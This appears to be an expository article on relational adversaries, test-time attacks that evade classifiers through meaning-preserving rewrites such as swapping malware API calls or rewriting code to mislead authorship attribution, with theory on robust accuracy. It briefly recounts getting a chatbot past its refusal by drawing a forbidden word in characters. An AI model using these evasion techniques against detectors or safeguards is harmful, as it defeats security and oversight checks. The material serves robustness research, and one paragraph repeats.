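# Relational adversaries: test-time attacks built from meaning-preserving transformations

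## Test-time attacks and the limits of the norm ball

A relational adversary is an attacker who tries to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer by rewriting its input without changing the input's meaning. For example, a malware author might replace one system call with another that does the same job, or a programmer who wants to stay anonymous might turn `for` loops into `while` loops. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) defines this attacker by a set of allowed transformations (formally a relation, defined in the next section). Most research on such attacks instead limits the attacker to a small distance around the original input, and the case for using relations starts with the situations where that limit fails.

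### Classifiers, attacks and accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for instance, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Engineers train the classifier on examples with known labels, then freeze it and deploy it. A test-time attack changes only the input to the frozen model, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. An altered input that makes the model return the wrong label is called an adversarial example.

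An attack of this kind is valid only if it leaves the true label unchanged. The true label is the one a competent human judge or a formal specification would give, regardless of the model's output. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement as a birthday greeting, the filter is right to deliver it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters and defences. For example, a spammer who has downloaded the filter can calculate which word to change. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like a spammer with a test account who watches which messages arrive. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they show the worst case. Wang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker because defences that depend on secrecy have proved fragile.

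For images, the limit on how far the attacker may go is usually geometric. An image is a list of numbers, so the change from x to z is also a list, z − x, and an L_p norm measures its size. The L_∞ norm is the largest change in any single number, and the L_2 norm is Euclidean length. The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L_∞ ball of radius 0.01 around x contains every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than 0.01.

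Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for this choice. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, but classifiers do. In the paper's example, a perturbation of size ε = 0.007, about the smallest step the encoding can represent, made an image network classify a panda as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

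Their explanation needs only a linear score, w·x. The attacker adds ε to coordinates with positive weights and subtracts ε from those with negative weights. This raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 10,000 coordinates, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 10, though no coordinate moves by more than 0.01. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) in place of the weights, and changes each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step.

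Two numbers describe how a classifier fares. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly: a filter that gets 90 of 100 ordinary emails right has a clean accuracy of 90%. Robust accuracy is stricter. Write T(x) for the reachable set, meaning every input that the attacker can produce from x, including x itself. Robust accuracy is then

Pr[ f(z) = y for every z in T(x) ],

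where y is the true label of x. If the spammer can find a fooling version of 60 of those 90 emails, robust accuracy is 30%. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because x is in T(x).

These numbers need two caveats. Giving the same answer everywhere in T(x) does not by itself make a model useful, since a filter that marks every email as spam is perfectly robust. Also, researchers usually measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the published figure is an upper bound. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the same point about attacks on images, where one failed search is no evidence that a model is robust.

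The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on the worst altered version of each example that an attack algorithm can find. For the spam filter, engineers would swap each training email for the rewording that the current filter handles worst, and keep its label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version of this on handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the form that became standard:

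min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, E is the average over examples and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried.

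That formula does not require S to be a ball. Mądry and colleagues chose the L_∞ ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to later work. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), on models that control robots, still calls the L_∞-bounded attack "the field-standard threat model".

### Where distance goes wrong

If a black 28×28 image contains a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right makes no difference to a person. But it changes 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L_∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, so any L_∞ ball around the original that includes the shifted image also includes every other image of that size. Euclidean distance is also a poor guide, because the shifted image is farther from the original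 (√40, about 6.3) than an image with the line erased (√20, about 4.5).

So no choice of radius makes the norm ball adequate here. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that closeness in an L_p norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary. Their attack tried a grid of 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on small colour photographs, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Training a network to withstand small pixel changes did not make it withstand rotations. This finding matters most here, and it does not depend on the exact figures, which come from 2017 networks and a generous rotation limit.

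Changing the hue of a photograph can also leave its objects recognisable while greatly changing almost every pixel value. *TaFD* (2026) describes robustness to norm-bounded attacks as competing during training with robustness to changes such as recolouring, since norm-bounded attacks mostly disturb fine texture while recolouring affects the whole picture.

For text, it is not even obvious how to measure distance. "The film bored me" and "I found that movie tedious" have no words in common, but any reader would recognize both as negative reviews. NIST gives a stranger case, in which an attacker draws a forbidden word using typed characters. A chatbot that refuses a prompt containing the plain word answers the one containing the drawing, although NIST puts the distance in meaning between the two prompts at exactly zero.

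Wang and colleagues had programs in mind. A program uses operating system services through named functions, called API calls, and often several of them do the same job. A malware author can exchange one for another, or bundle the malware with a video game. The malicious behaviour stays the same, but the program's appearance changes drastically. One detector in their tests receives each Windows program as a list of 22,761 zeros and ones, one for each API call the program might use. Even the smallest change to this list has L_∞ size 1. Counting the flipped entries gives a finer scale, but the count only reflects how many API calls the bundled game adds, which has no bearing on whether the file is dangerous.

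The norm ball also errs in the other direction. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the model's lists of numbers, from the problem space of real objects such as apps. An attacker who finds a nearby list of numbers that fools the model still has to build an app that produces it, and often there is no direct way to turn the numbers back into a program. A ball in feature space therefore misses changes that a malware author can easily make and includes others that the author cannot make.

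Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object on different grounds in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They question whether attackers need their changes to be invisible. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright check. The viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture, or even a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. With malware, there may be no human viewer to fool, and the file only has to keep working.

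The available evidence on real attackers fits this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimization. The study covers only one product and the samples it marked as uncertain, so it cannot show how common such tricks are, but it does suggest that people with something to gain try simple transformations first.

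Researchers still have good reasons to use the norm ball. It is exact, different laboratories can use the same one, and defining it requires no knowledge of what the images show. At a small radius, hardly anyone would dispute that the true label stays the same. Zhao defends it as a threat model on these grounds, but denies that it is "a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Some researchers keep the geometric approach but change the shape. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that stretches along the directions in which neighbouring images in the data vary, so that it can include an X-ray in which a lesion has grown slightly larger. This looks promising for images but offers much less for replacing one API call with another, where there is no continuous direction to stretch along.

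### From network traffic to relations

Normalization was used as a defence before relational adversaries were defined as a threat model. By 2001 many sites used intrusion detection systems, which watch incoming network packets for signs of an attack. Packet streams can be ambiguous. Two packets may carry different contents for the same stretch of a message, and computers differ in which version they keep, so an attacker can make the monitor see one message while the target receives another. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a device called a normalizer, which sits in front of the monitor and rewrites the stream so that it can be read in only one way. Their prototype handled 100,000 packets a second. They also worried about how much this rewriting damages the meaning of what the two ends of the connection send each other, a concern that also applies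 to other uses of normalization. Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha, who later co-wrote the relational paper, were among those who applied the idea to malware in 2007.

Attacks on learned models developed separately. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, before the 2013 results on images made them famous. From 2017 on, several groups evaded malware detectors by adding redundant API calls to a program, which doesn't change its behaviour.

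*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) attacks models that identify a programmer by coding style. Its black-box attack chains edits that preserve what the code does, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or one way of printing output with another. On code by 204 programmers, the attack reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also be used to frame a programmer, since on average 77% to 81% of the others in a group could pass their code off as that programmer's.

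Pierazzi and colleagues drew this work together, arguing that an attack on real objects should state which transformations are available, which semantics they preserve, whether the result looks plausible, and whether it survives routine clean-up such as removing dead code. These requirements do not include a distance between the original and modified objects. The team's attack on Android apps took a few minutes per app.

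Earlier work still lacked a single mathematical object to prove things about. Wang and colleagues supplied the relation, together with an attacker who may apply its transformations in any order and any number of times. They first posted the work in 2020 under the name "logical adversaries" and published it in 2022 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to source code in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, and cite the normalization of network traffic as an earlier use of it. Programs remain the most natural place to test the idea. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) applies meaning-preserving transformations to models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code are similar, and finds that robustness depends heavily on the whole pipeline, starting with how the code is cleaned up before the model receives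 it.

Replacing the norm ball with a relation changes what a classifier must guarantee. Within a ball, it has to keep the same answer only over a small region, but a chain of meaning-preserving rewrites can lead to an input that looks nothing like the original, and the answer has to stay the same at every step. Someone also has to decide which rewrites preserve meaning. This takes many judgements, whereas a ball's radius is a single number, and no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs do the same thing. For their malware experiments, Wang and colleagues relied on expert knowledge to draw up nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent API calls. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that attacker and defender work from the same relation.

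## How a relation defines what an attacker can reach

A relation R is a set of pairs of inputs. The pair (x, z) belongs to R when one allowed transformation turns x into z, which Wang and colleagues write as x → z. If a spammer may replace "film" with "movie", then R contains the pair ("a dull film", "a dull movie") and a similar pair for every other text that includes "film". The defender lists transformations instead of individual pairs, and each transformation t contributes the pair (x, t(x)) for every input x it applies to. R can be pictured as a graph with a point for every possible input and an arrow for every pair.

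### Single steps and chains

An attacker who has made one change can usually make another. Write x →* z if x = z, or if there is a chain

x = z₀ → z₁ → … → z_k = z

in which every step is in R. Mathematicians call →* the reflexive-transitive closure of R. "Reflexive" covers the case of no steps at all, and "transitive" means that two chains joined end to end count as a chain. A relational adversary is an attacker whose reachable set is

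T(x) = { z : x →* z }.

On the graph, T(x) contains x and every point reachable from x by following arrows. So if z is in T(x), everything in T(z) is also in T(x). An attacker therefore gains no new options by starting from an already disguised copy of x.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a short program, p₀. The first transformation rewrites its `for` loop as a `while` loop, giving p₁. The second replaces the printing command `printf` with `cout`, giving p₂. The third replaces the numbers 0 and 1, where they stand for truth values, with `false` and `true`, giving p₃. All four programs behave identically. The example has no direct arrow from p₀ to p₃, but p₀ →* p₃ holds, so p₃ is in T(p₀). The 2020 version of the work uses the same three edits to show an attack on authorship attribution, in which the model credits the final program to a different author.

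With only these three arrows, T(p₀) has four members and T(p₃) contains only p₃. But the three edits are independent, so a programmer could make them in any order or leave some out. If R allows that, the attacker can reach 2³ = 8 versions from p₀, and the chain above is one of six routes to p₃. If R also contains the reverse edits, such as `while` back to `for`, the attacker can get from any of the eight versions to any other.

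### The shapes a relation can take

Some transformations work in only one direction. A malware author can add a redundant API call to a program, but deleting a call that the program needs would break it. In the malware detector's list of 22,761 zeros and ones, adding a call changes a 0 to a 1. A program that uses 100 of the calls can therefore reach 2^22,661 different lists, including the one that is all ones. Every other program can reach that list too, so two programs can share a reachable input even if neither can reach the other. A classifier that gave the same answer across every program's reachable set would have to give all programs the same label. But people who write harmless software have no reason to evade detection, so a detector's answer only needs to stay the same across the reachable set of each malware program.

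Other changes are reversible, such as swapping an API call for an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues define an equivalence group as a set of inputs in which x →* z and z →* x hold for every two members, and to which no other input can be added. An input that has this two-way relation with no other input forms a group by itself, so every input belongs to exactly one group.

Equivalence groups and reachable sets can differ. Suppose a program needs either call A or its equivalent, call B, and the attacker may swap A and B or add a harmless call C.

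| Calls in the starting program | Reachable set | Equivalence group |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A}, {B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A}, {B} |
| B | {A}, {B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A}, {B} |
| A and C | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| B and C | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |

Members of a group always have the same reachable set, but one-way arrows can lead out of the group. The 2020 version of the work grouped inputs without regard to the direction of the arrows, which would put all four of these programs together. The 2022 version takes direction into account, so two inputs share a group only if the attacker can turn each into the other.

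Image transformations often have more structure. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives the example of rotating an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These rotations form a group in the algebraic sense, which is different from an "equivalence group". The set includes doing nothing, each rotation can be undone by a rotation in the set, and any two in succession equal a single rotation in the set. The orbit of an image is the set of images the group can turn it into, here at most four. Every image in an orbit has that same orbit, so orbits divide the input space into non-overlapping sets. Chaining rotations doesn't let an attacker reach more images, because the result is always available in one step, as when two quarter turns make a half turn.

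Many image transformations do not form a group. Cropping, for example, discards pixels that the attacker cannot recover. The rotations of up to 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues tried do not form a group either, because two of them can add up to 60 degrees. If an attacker could chain them, six 30-degree turns in the same direction would make a handwritten 6 look something like a 9, so long chains can lose the original meaning.

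With text, the main difficulty is the number of variants. If each of n words has k choices, counting the original word, and the attacker chooses independently for each, there are kⁿ versions of the text. A 20-word message with five choices per word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Wang and colleagues make the same calculation for a program with n API calls. Every version of the message is at most 20 single-word swaps from the original, so a short list of rules can produce an enormous reachable set within a few steps. This formula applies only if the choices for each position stay fixed. If the attacker may look up synonyms of synonyms, "bright" can become "clever" and then "cunning", and k must count every word such a chain can reach.

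### The norm ball as a one-step relation

A relation can also describe small distances. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let R contain (x, z) whenever x and z differ by at most 0.1. Starting from 0, the attacker can reach 0.1 in one step, 0.2 in two and 1 in ten. The attacker can reach every number in the interval from any other starting point too, so T(x) is the whole interval for every x. A classifier f is robust at x if f(z) = f(x) for every z in T(x), which here requires f to be constant. Under closure, then, a classifier that uses both labels is not robust at any point in the interval.

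A norm ball is a relation that the attacker may apply only once. For a radius of 0.1, the relation is the same R, but an attacker starting from 0 can reach only the numbers from 0 to 0.1.

Against the one-step attacker, it is also impossible for a useful classifier to be robust at *every* point. Robustness at 0 requires f(0) = f(0.1), robustness at 0.1 requires f(0.1) = f(0.2), and so on. The same argument covers the numbers in between, so f must give every number the same label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier on real-valued features that uses more than one label fails to be robust somewhere, however small the radius. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) handles this by adding an extra answer, which the model gives when it cannot certify the point.

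The two attackers differ in how many inputs they can affect. Suppose a classifier answers "no" below 0.5 and "yes" from 0.5 upwards, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one step of 0.1, the attacker can change the answer only for inputs between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the classifier is robust on 80% of inputs. This falls to 60% with two steps and to zero with five. A classifier can do well against a norm-ball attacker if most of the data lie far from its decision boundary, but that distance doesn't protect it against unlimited chains of steps unless there is a gap that no step crosses. If inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 could not exist, no step of 0.1 would connect the two sides, and the same classifier would be robust everywhere. Discrete transformations often leave such gaps; for example, no sequence of correct loop rewrites turns a sorting program into a word processor.

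### Step budgets and costs

T_b(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from x in at most b steps. T₀(x) contains only x, the sets grow with b, and T(x) is their union. For a norm ball in ordinary space, a budget of b steps only multiplies the radius by b, but for word swaps the budget matters much more. In the 20-word message with five choices per word, an attacker who may change at most two words can reach 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 versions, including the original, compared with 95 trillion for an attacker who may change them all.

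*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks with different transformation budgets on models that suggest a name for a piece of code. Its "k-adversary" applies a sequence of k transformations from a list of eight, such as renaming a variable or inserting code that never runs. On one Java collection, an ordinarily trained model scored 32.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing words in the name. One transformation reduced this to 17.2 and five reduced it to 9.8. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of length five, and the team tried only a random sample, so the worst-case score may be lower.

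Their results also suggest that testing transformations one at a time can be misleading. Unrolling a `while` loop had no effect by itself on one of the models, but it made other transformations more damaging. But a model trained only against single transformations fell from 37.8 to 29.7 under the five-step attack, much less than the ordinary model did. Robustness to one step can therefore carry over to several, although the interval example shows that this is not guaranteed.

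Under closure, the attacker gains nothing by starting from an altered copy. With a budget of two steps, however, an attacker who starts from a copy already two steps away can reach inputs four steps from the original, so the defender has to know which version counts as the original. This seems artificial for malware, because an author can start this month from last month's disguised file. Budgets make more sense where each change uses up some of the attacker's resources, or where a reader would notice too many changes.

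One way to set the limit is to give each kind of edit its own budget, as *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) does. If the attacker may delete one common word from "They are at school", the reachable set contains the original, "They at school" and "They are school". Edits also may not overlap. An attacker who replaces "nice" with "pleasant" cannot then swap the "e" and "a" in "pleasant", even if the budget still allows a swap. Under closure, the attacker could apply the second edit to the result of the first.

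*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) assigns a cost to every arrow and adds up the costs along the path, so the budget can be an amount of money. Its toy example is a detector for automated Twitter accounts that uses an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each arrow changes one of these numbers by one and costs 1, so making the account appear three days older costs 3. (A more realistic graph would drop the arrows that make an account younger.) Each input's robustness is then a number, the lowest cost of any path to a wrong answer, whereas under closure an input is either robust or not.

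Sometimes the attacker's own interests limit how far they go. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a favourable decision, as when a loan applicant opens an extra bank account to look more creditworthy. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) represents the possible changes as a "manipulation graph". A favourable decision adds at most 1 to a person's utility and each step subtracts 1, so nobody gains by taking more than one step. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses this kind of graph, and points out that such changes hurt the decision-maker only when the person should have been refused, because an applicant who deserved the loan and games the system to get it still receives the right decision.

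### Choosing a transformation before or after seeing the input

Learning theorists often start from a perturbation set U(x), the set of everything the attacker may turn x into, instead of a relation. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) allows any nonempty U(x), including norm balls. This is more general than a relational adversary with unlimited steps. A perturbation set comes from such an adversary exactly when x is always in U(x), and U(z) lies inside U(x) whenever z is in U(x). Norm balls generally fail the second condition.

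Other papers describe the attacker by a set of functions, each of which transforms every input, rather than by a set U(x) for each input x. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that the two descriptions are interchangeable. Given the functions, U(x) is the set of results from applying each of them to x. Given the sets, there is one function for each x and each z in U(x), which sends x to z and every other input to some default member of its own set. Together these functions produce exactly the sets U(x). A reachable set contains the input itself, so the input can be the default, and each function then changes at most one input.

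The equivalence assumes that the attacker chooses a function after seeing the input, as a relational adversary does. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) considers an attacker who must choose a transformation beforehand. Suppose a spammer can disguise either the word "free" or the word "prize". Half of the messages get past the filter only with the first disguise, and the rest only with the second. A spammer who chooses a disguise for each message gets them all through, but one who must use the same disguise every time gets only half through.

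In symbols, the error rates that the two attackers can cause are

choosing for each input: E[ max over z in T(x) of 1{f(z) ≠ y} ]

committing beforehand: max over t of E[ 1{f(t(x)) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If every t(x) is in T(x), the second rate can never exceed the first. Montasser, Shao and Abbe acknowledge that their attacker is less general than the usual one, but several real attacks fit the description. Someone can print an adversarial patch once and stick it on many objects, and an attack prompt for a language model can be written before anyone knows which request it will accompany.

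How much commitment weakens the attacker depends on which functions the attacker can choose from. If each function replaces only one input, as in the proof by Raman and colleagues, a committed attacker can fool the classifier on just that input. If the attacker can commit to any rule, including "search T(x) for something that fools f", commitment makes no difference as long as each input has a single true label. Raman and colleagues also study a weaker, "lazy" attacker who draws a transformation at random. One of their criteria counts the classifier as failing on an input only if more than a fixed share of the draws would fool it.

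### Why the defender is assumed to know the relation

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker and defender both know R by comparing it to the choice of norm and radius in research on norm balls. They argue that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown reachable set. This seems right for proofs, since a guarantee must specify the inputs it covers. The assumption is stronger in practice, because an attacker may discover a transformation the defender never listed.

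Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a learner can achieve without an explicit description of the inputs an attacker can reach. They observe that researchers often settle for simple sets such as norm balls, partly because training methods need such a description. In their main alternative, the learner submits a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that the classifier is correct on the whole reachable set or returns an input that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that learning is possible in this setting for exactly those families of classifiers that can also be learned from a stream of examples with a bounded number of mistakes.

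The three researchers recognise that this mostly moves the problem, because whoever builds the oracle still has to specify the reachable set inside it. Perfect attacks are generally too hard to compute, even for simple sets. The researchers therefore also consider imperfect attacks, and a learner that observes a real attacker and updates the classifier after each successful attack. This learner needs no list of transformations in advance, but it has to detect the attacks and find out the true labels afterwards.

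## What a robust classifier must guarantee, and what that costs in accuracy

The relation the defender specifies determines what a robust classifier must satisfy. Wang and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a classifier f is robust at every input exactly when f(x) = f(z) for every arrow x → z in the relation. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the labels of the inputs the arrows connect. Requiring robustness at every input can also lower accuracy more than requiring it only at inputs that actually occur.

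### The same answer at both ends of every arrow

The 2022 paper states the proposition without proof, but the proof is short. The classifier f is robust at x if f(z) = f(x) for every z in T(x).

Suppose f is robust at every input, and let x → z be any arrow. A single arrow counts as a chain, so z is in T(x), and robustness at x gives f(z) = f(x).

Suppose instead that f gives the same answer at both ends of every arrow. Take any x and any z in T(x). If z = x, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise there is a chain x = z₀ → z₁ → … → z_k = z, and f(z₀) = f(z₁) = … = f(z_k), so f(z) = f(x).

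By the proposition, a designer only needs to check single transformations to rule out attacks that chain any number of them. For example, if the designer can show that no single synonym swap changes the filter's answer, then no sequence of swaps can change it, however long.

The arrow x → z forces f(x) = f(z), just as the arrow z → x would. The requirement therefore spreads through every set of inputs connected by arrows, followed in either direction. Graph theorists call a maximal set of this kind a weakly connected component. The 2020 version by Wang and colleagues states that f must give the same label to every input in a component. Two inputs can be in the same component even if the attacker can't turn either into the other, because both lead to some third input or some third input leads to both.

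So the designer's only choice is one label per component, and the best choice is whichever label is most common there. Writing μ(x) for the probability that x turns up and Pr(l | x) for the probability that its label is l, the highest accuracy available is

sum over components C of ( max over labels l of Σ μ(x)·Pr(l | x), summed over x in C ).

Adding an arrow between two inputs can never raise the highest accuracy a robust classifier can reach. The arrow changes nothing if it falls inside a component or joins two components with the same most common label. If their most common labels differ, the classifier must give the merged component a single label, and accuracy drops. A defender who adds transformations to the list as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy with each one.

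### Robustness is not robust accuracy

Proposition 1 covers every possible input, whereas robust accuracy counts only inputs that occur in the data and that the classifier gets right. Wang and colleagues also measure robustness, the probability that f gives the same answer for every input in T(x), whether or not that answer is right. If 60% of mail is spam, a filter that marks everything as spam has a robustness of 100% and a robust accuracy of 60%.

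If 60% of mail is spam, a filter that marks everything as spam has a robustness of 100% and a robust accuracy of 60%.

A classifier can violate the condition in Proposition 1, constancy along arrows, and still have the best possible robust accuracy. If x → z but x never occurs, answering differently on x and z doesn't lower robust accuracy. The case where x is rare matters more. Getting x wrong may then allow a classifier to get several common inputs right, which it couldn't do if it had to be constant along arrows.

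If f gives the same output before and after every allowed transformation, then whenever it classifies x correctly, it also classifies everything in T(x) correctly. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are therefore equal.

### What an arrow costs

A meaning-preserving arrow can join inputs with different labels, though this seems contradictory. The 2020 version by Wang and colleagues illustrates this with an invented case. Some zip tools and some ransomware produce the same list of features, x, so a detector can't tell them apart. The makers of the zip tools agree to add a pattern that changes their list to z without affecting what their programs do. In data collected at that point, x is mostly ransomware and z is always a zip tool. But a ransomware author can learn the pattern and add it too, which changes the program's list to z while leaving it ransomware.

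The transformation x → z preserves the program's meaning, but the most likely labels for features x and z differ. From here on, an input's label means the label that unaltered examples with the same features usually have.

If x → z and both have the same label, requiring a classifier to give them the same answer need not reduce accuracy, since a classifier that is right about both already does so.

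Suppose an attacker can transform two inputs, x and z, into each other. Input x is malware and occurs with probability 0.6, while z is harmless and occurs with probability 0.4. Labelling both correctly gives 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Labelling both as malware gives 60% on each measure. Robustness therefore requires giving up clean accuracy, but 60% is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach here.

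Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two API calls that do the same job, one open-source and the other a secured version that requires authentication. Malware authors mostly use the open-source call because it is convenient, so its presence is a strong sign of malware. An attacker who gets past the authentication can switch to the secured call. A detector that ignores the difference will be less accurate on today's files, but Wang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "false sense of security". That seems right if attackers adapt, but if they don't, the defender has given up real accuracy without any benefit.

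**One input that leads to two outputs with different labels.** Here constancy can lower robust accuracy as well. The 2020 version gives x a probability of 0.02 and its two outputs z₁ and z₂ a probability of 0.49 each. The outputs cannot change into anything else, so a classifier can label both correctly, get x wrong, and reach a robust accuracy of 0.98. A constant classifier must give all three the same label and gets 0.49. (That figure assumes x has a label of its own. With only two labels available, x shares one with z₁ or z₂, and the constant classifier gets 0.51.)

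The team's software example is code injection, where x is an abstract function and z₁ and z₂ are versions of it filled in for different purposes. They conclude that requiring the same prediction for x, z₁ and z₂ makes no sense in most cases. They also say that all three patterns are common in program analysis, but they don't count how often each occurs.

If an attacker can transform two inputs with different labels into the same input z, no classifier can determine from z which one the attacker started with, so it must get one of the two wrong. Requiring the classifier's output to stay the same under every transformation treats this case like the reverse, where one input can be transformed into two with different labels, although the reverse case doesn't force an error on common inputs.

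### Seven inputs

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a spam filter can receive seven inputs.

| Input | Probability | Label | Arrows out | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | spam | to b | {a, b} |
| b | 0.20 | spam | to a | {a, b} |
| c | 0.20 | spam | to d | {c, d} |
| d | 0.10 | not spam | to c | {c, d} |
| e | 0.02 | spam | to f and g | {e, f, g} |
| f | 0.10 | spam | none | {f} |
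| g | 0.08 | not spam | none | {g} |

Inputs a and b have the same label, so the filter doesn't lose any accuracy on them. It can't get both c and d right under attack, because the attacker can turn either into the other. It should give up d, the rarer one, which lowers robust accuracy by 0.10. It also can't get both e and g right, because an attacker who starts from e can present g. Giving up e lowers robust accuracy by another 0.02. The best robust accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88.

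A classifier that is constant along every arrow must give a single label to each of the components {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f, g}. In {e, f, g}, spam has a probability of 0.12 and non-spam 0.08, so the classifier labels the component "spam" and misclassifies g rather than e. Its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.82, which is 0.06 lower than if it misclassified e instead.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
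|---|---|---|
| Labels all seven inputs correctly | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Answers "spam" except on g | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Best classifier that is constant along every arrow | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Spam is the most common label in all three components, so the best constant classifier, shown in the last row, labels everything as spam. It is perfectly robust but useless as a filter. A classifier that allows one broken arrow, e → g, recognises g and does better on both measures.

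Two-way arrows never cause this extra loss. Wang and colleagues prove that requiring the same answer for every input in an equivalence group leaves the best robust accuracy unchanged. Here, that would mean merging a with b and c with d, but leaving e, f and g unmerged.

### The conflict graph

With seven inputs, one can find the best robust accuracy by inspection. A general method for real data starts from the labelled examples instead of the arrows and uses a conflict graph. This graph has one point for each example, and an edge joins two examples if their labels differ and their reachable sets overlap. In the example above, the only edges are c–d and e–g. No edge joins f and g because no input is reachable from both.

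*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) uses this graph for problems with two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any number of classes.

Both allow the classifier to answer at random, with a probability for each label. For an example v with input x and label y, let q_v be the lowest probability, over all members of T(x), that the classifier answers y. If the classifier doesn't randomise, q_v is 1 when it answers y on every member of T(x) and 0 otherwise. If p_v is the probability of example v, robust accuracy is the sum of p_v·q_v over all examples, written p·q.

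If c and d can both become the same input z, the classifier's probabilities for "spam" and "not spam" at z add up to 1. Neither q_c nor q_d can exceed the probability of its own label at z, so q_c + q_d ≤ 1. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to any set of examples that all have different labels and can all become one shared input. The best possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which everything is a weighted sum:

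maximise p·q subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

The matrix B has a column for each example and a row for each such conflicting set, with a 1 where the example belongs to the set and a 0 elsewhere. Each example also counts as a set of one, so q_v ≤ 1.

These constraints are obviously necessary. The method is exact because they are also sufficient, so each q that satisfies them has a classifier that achieves it. At any input z, this classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest q_v among the examples with that label that can become z. The examples with these largest values have different labels and can all become z, so they form a row of B, and their values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label. Every example v then gets its correct label with probability at least q_v, wherever the attacker moves it.

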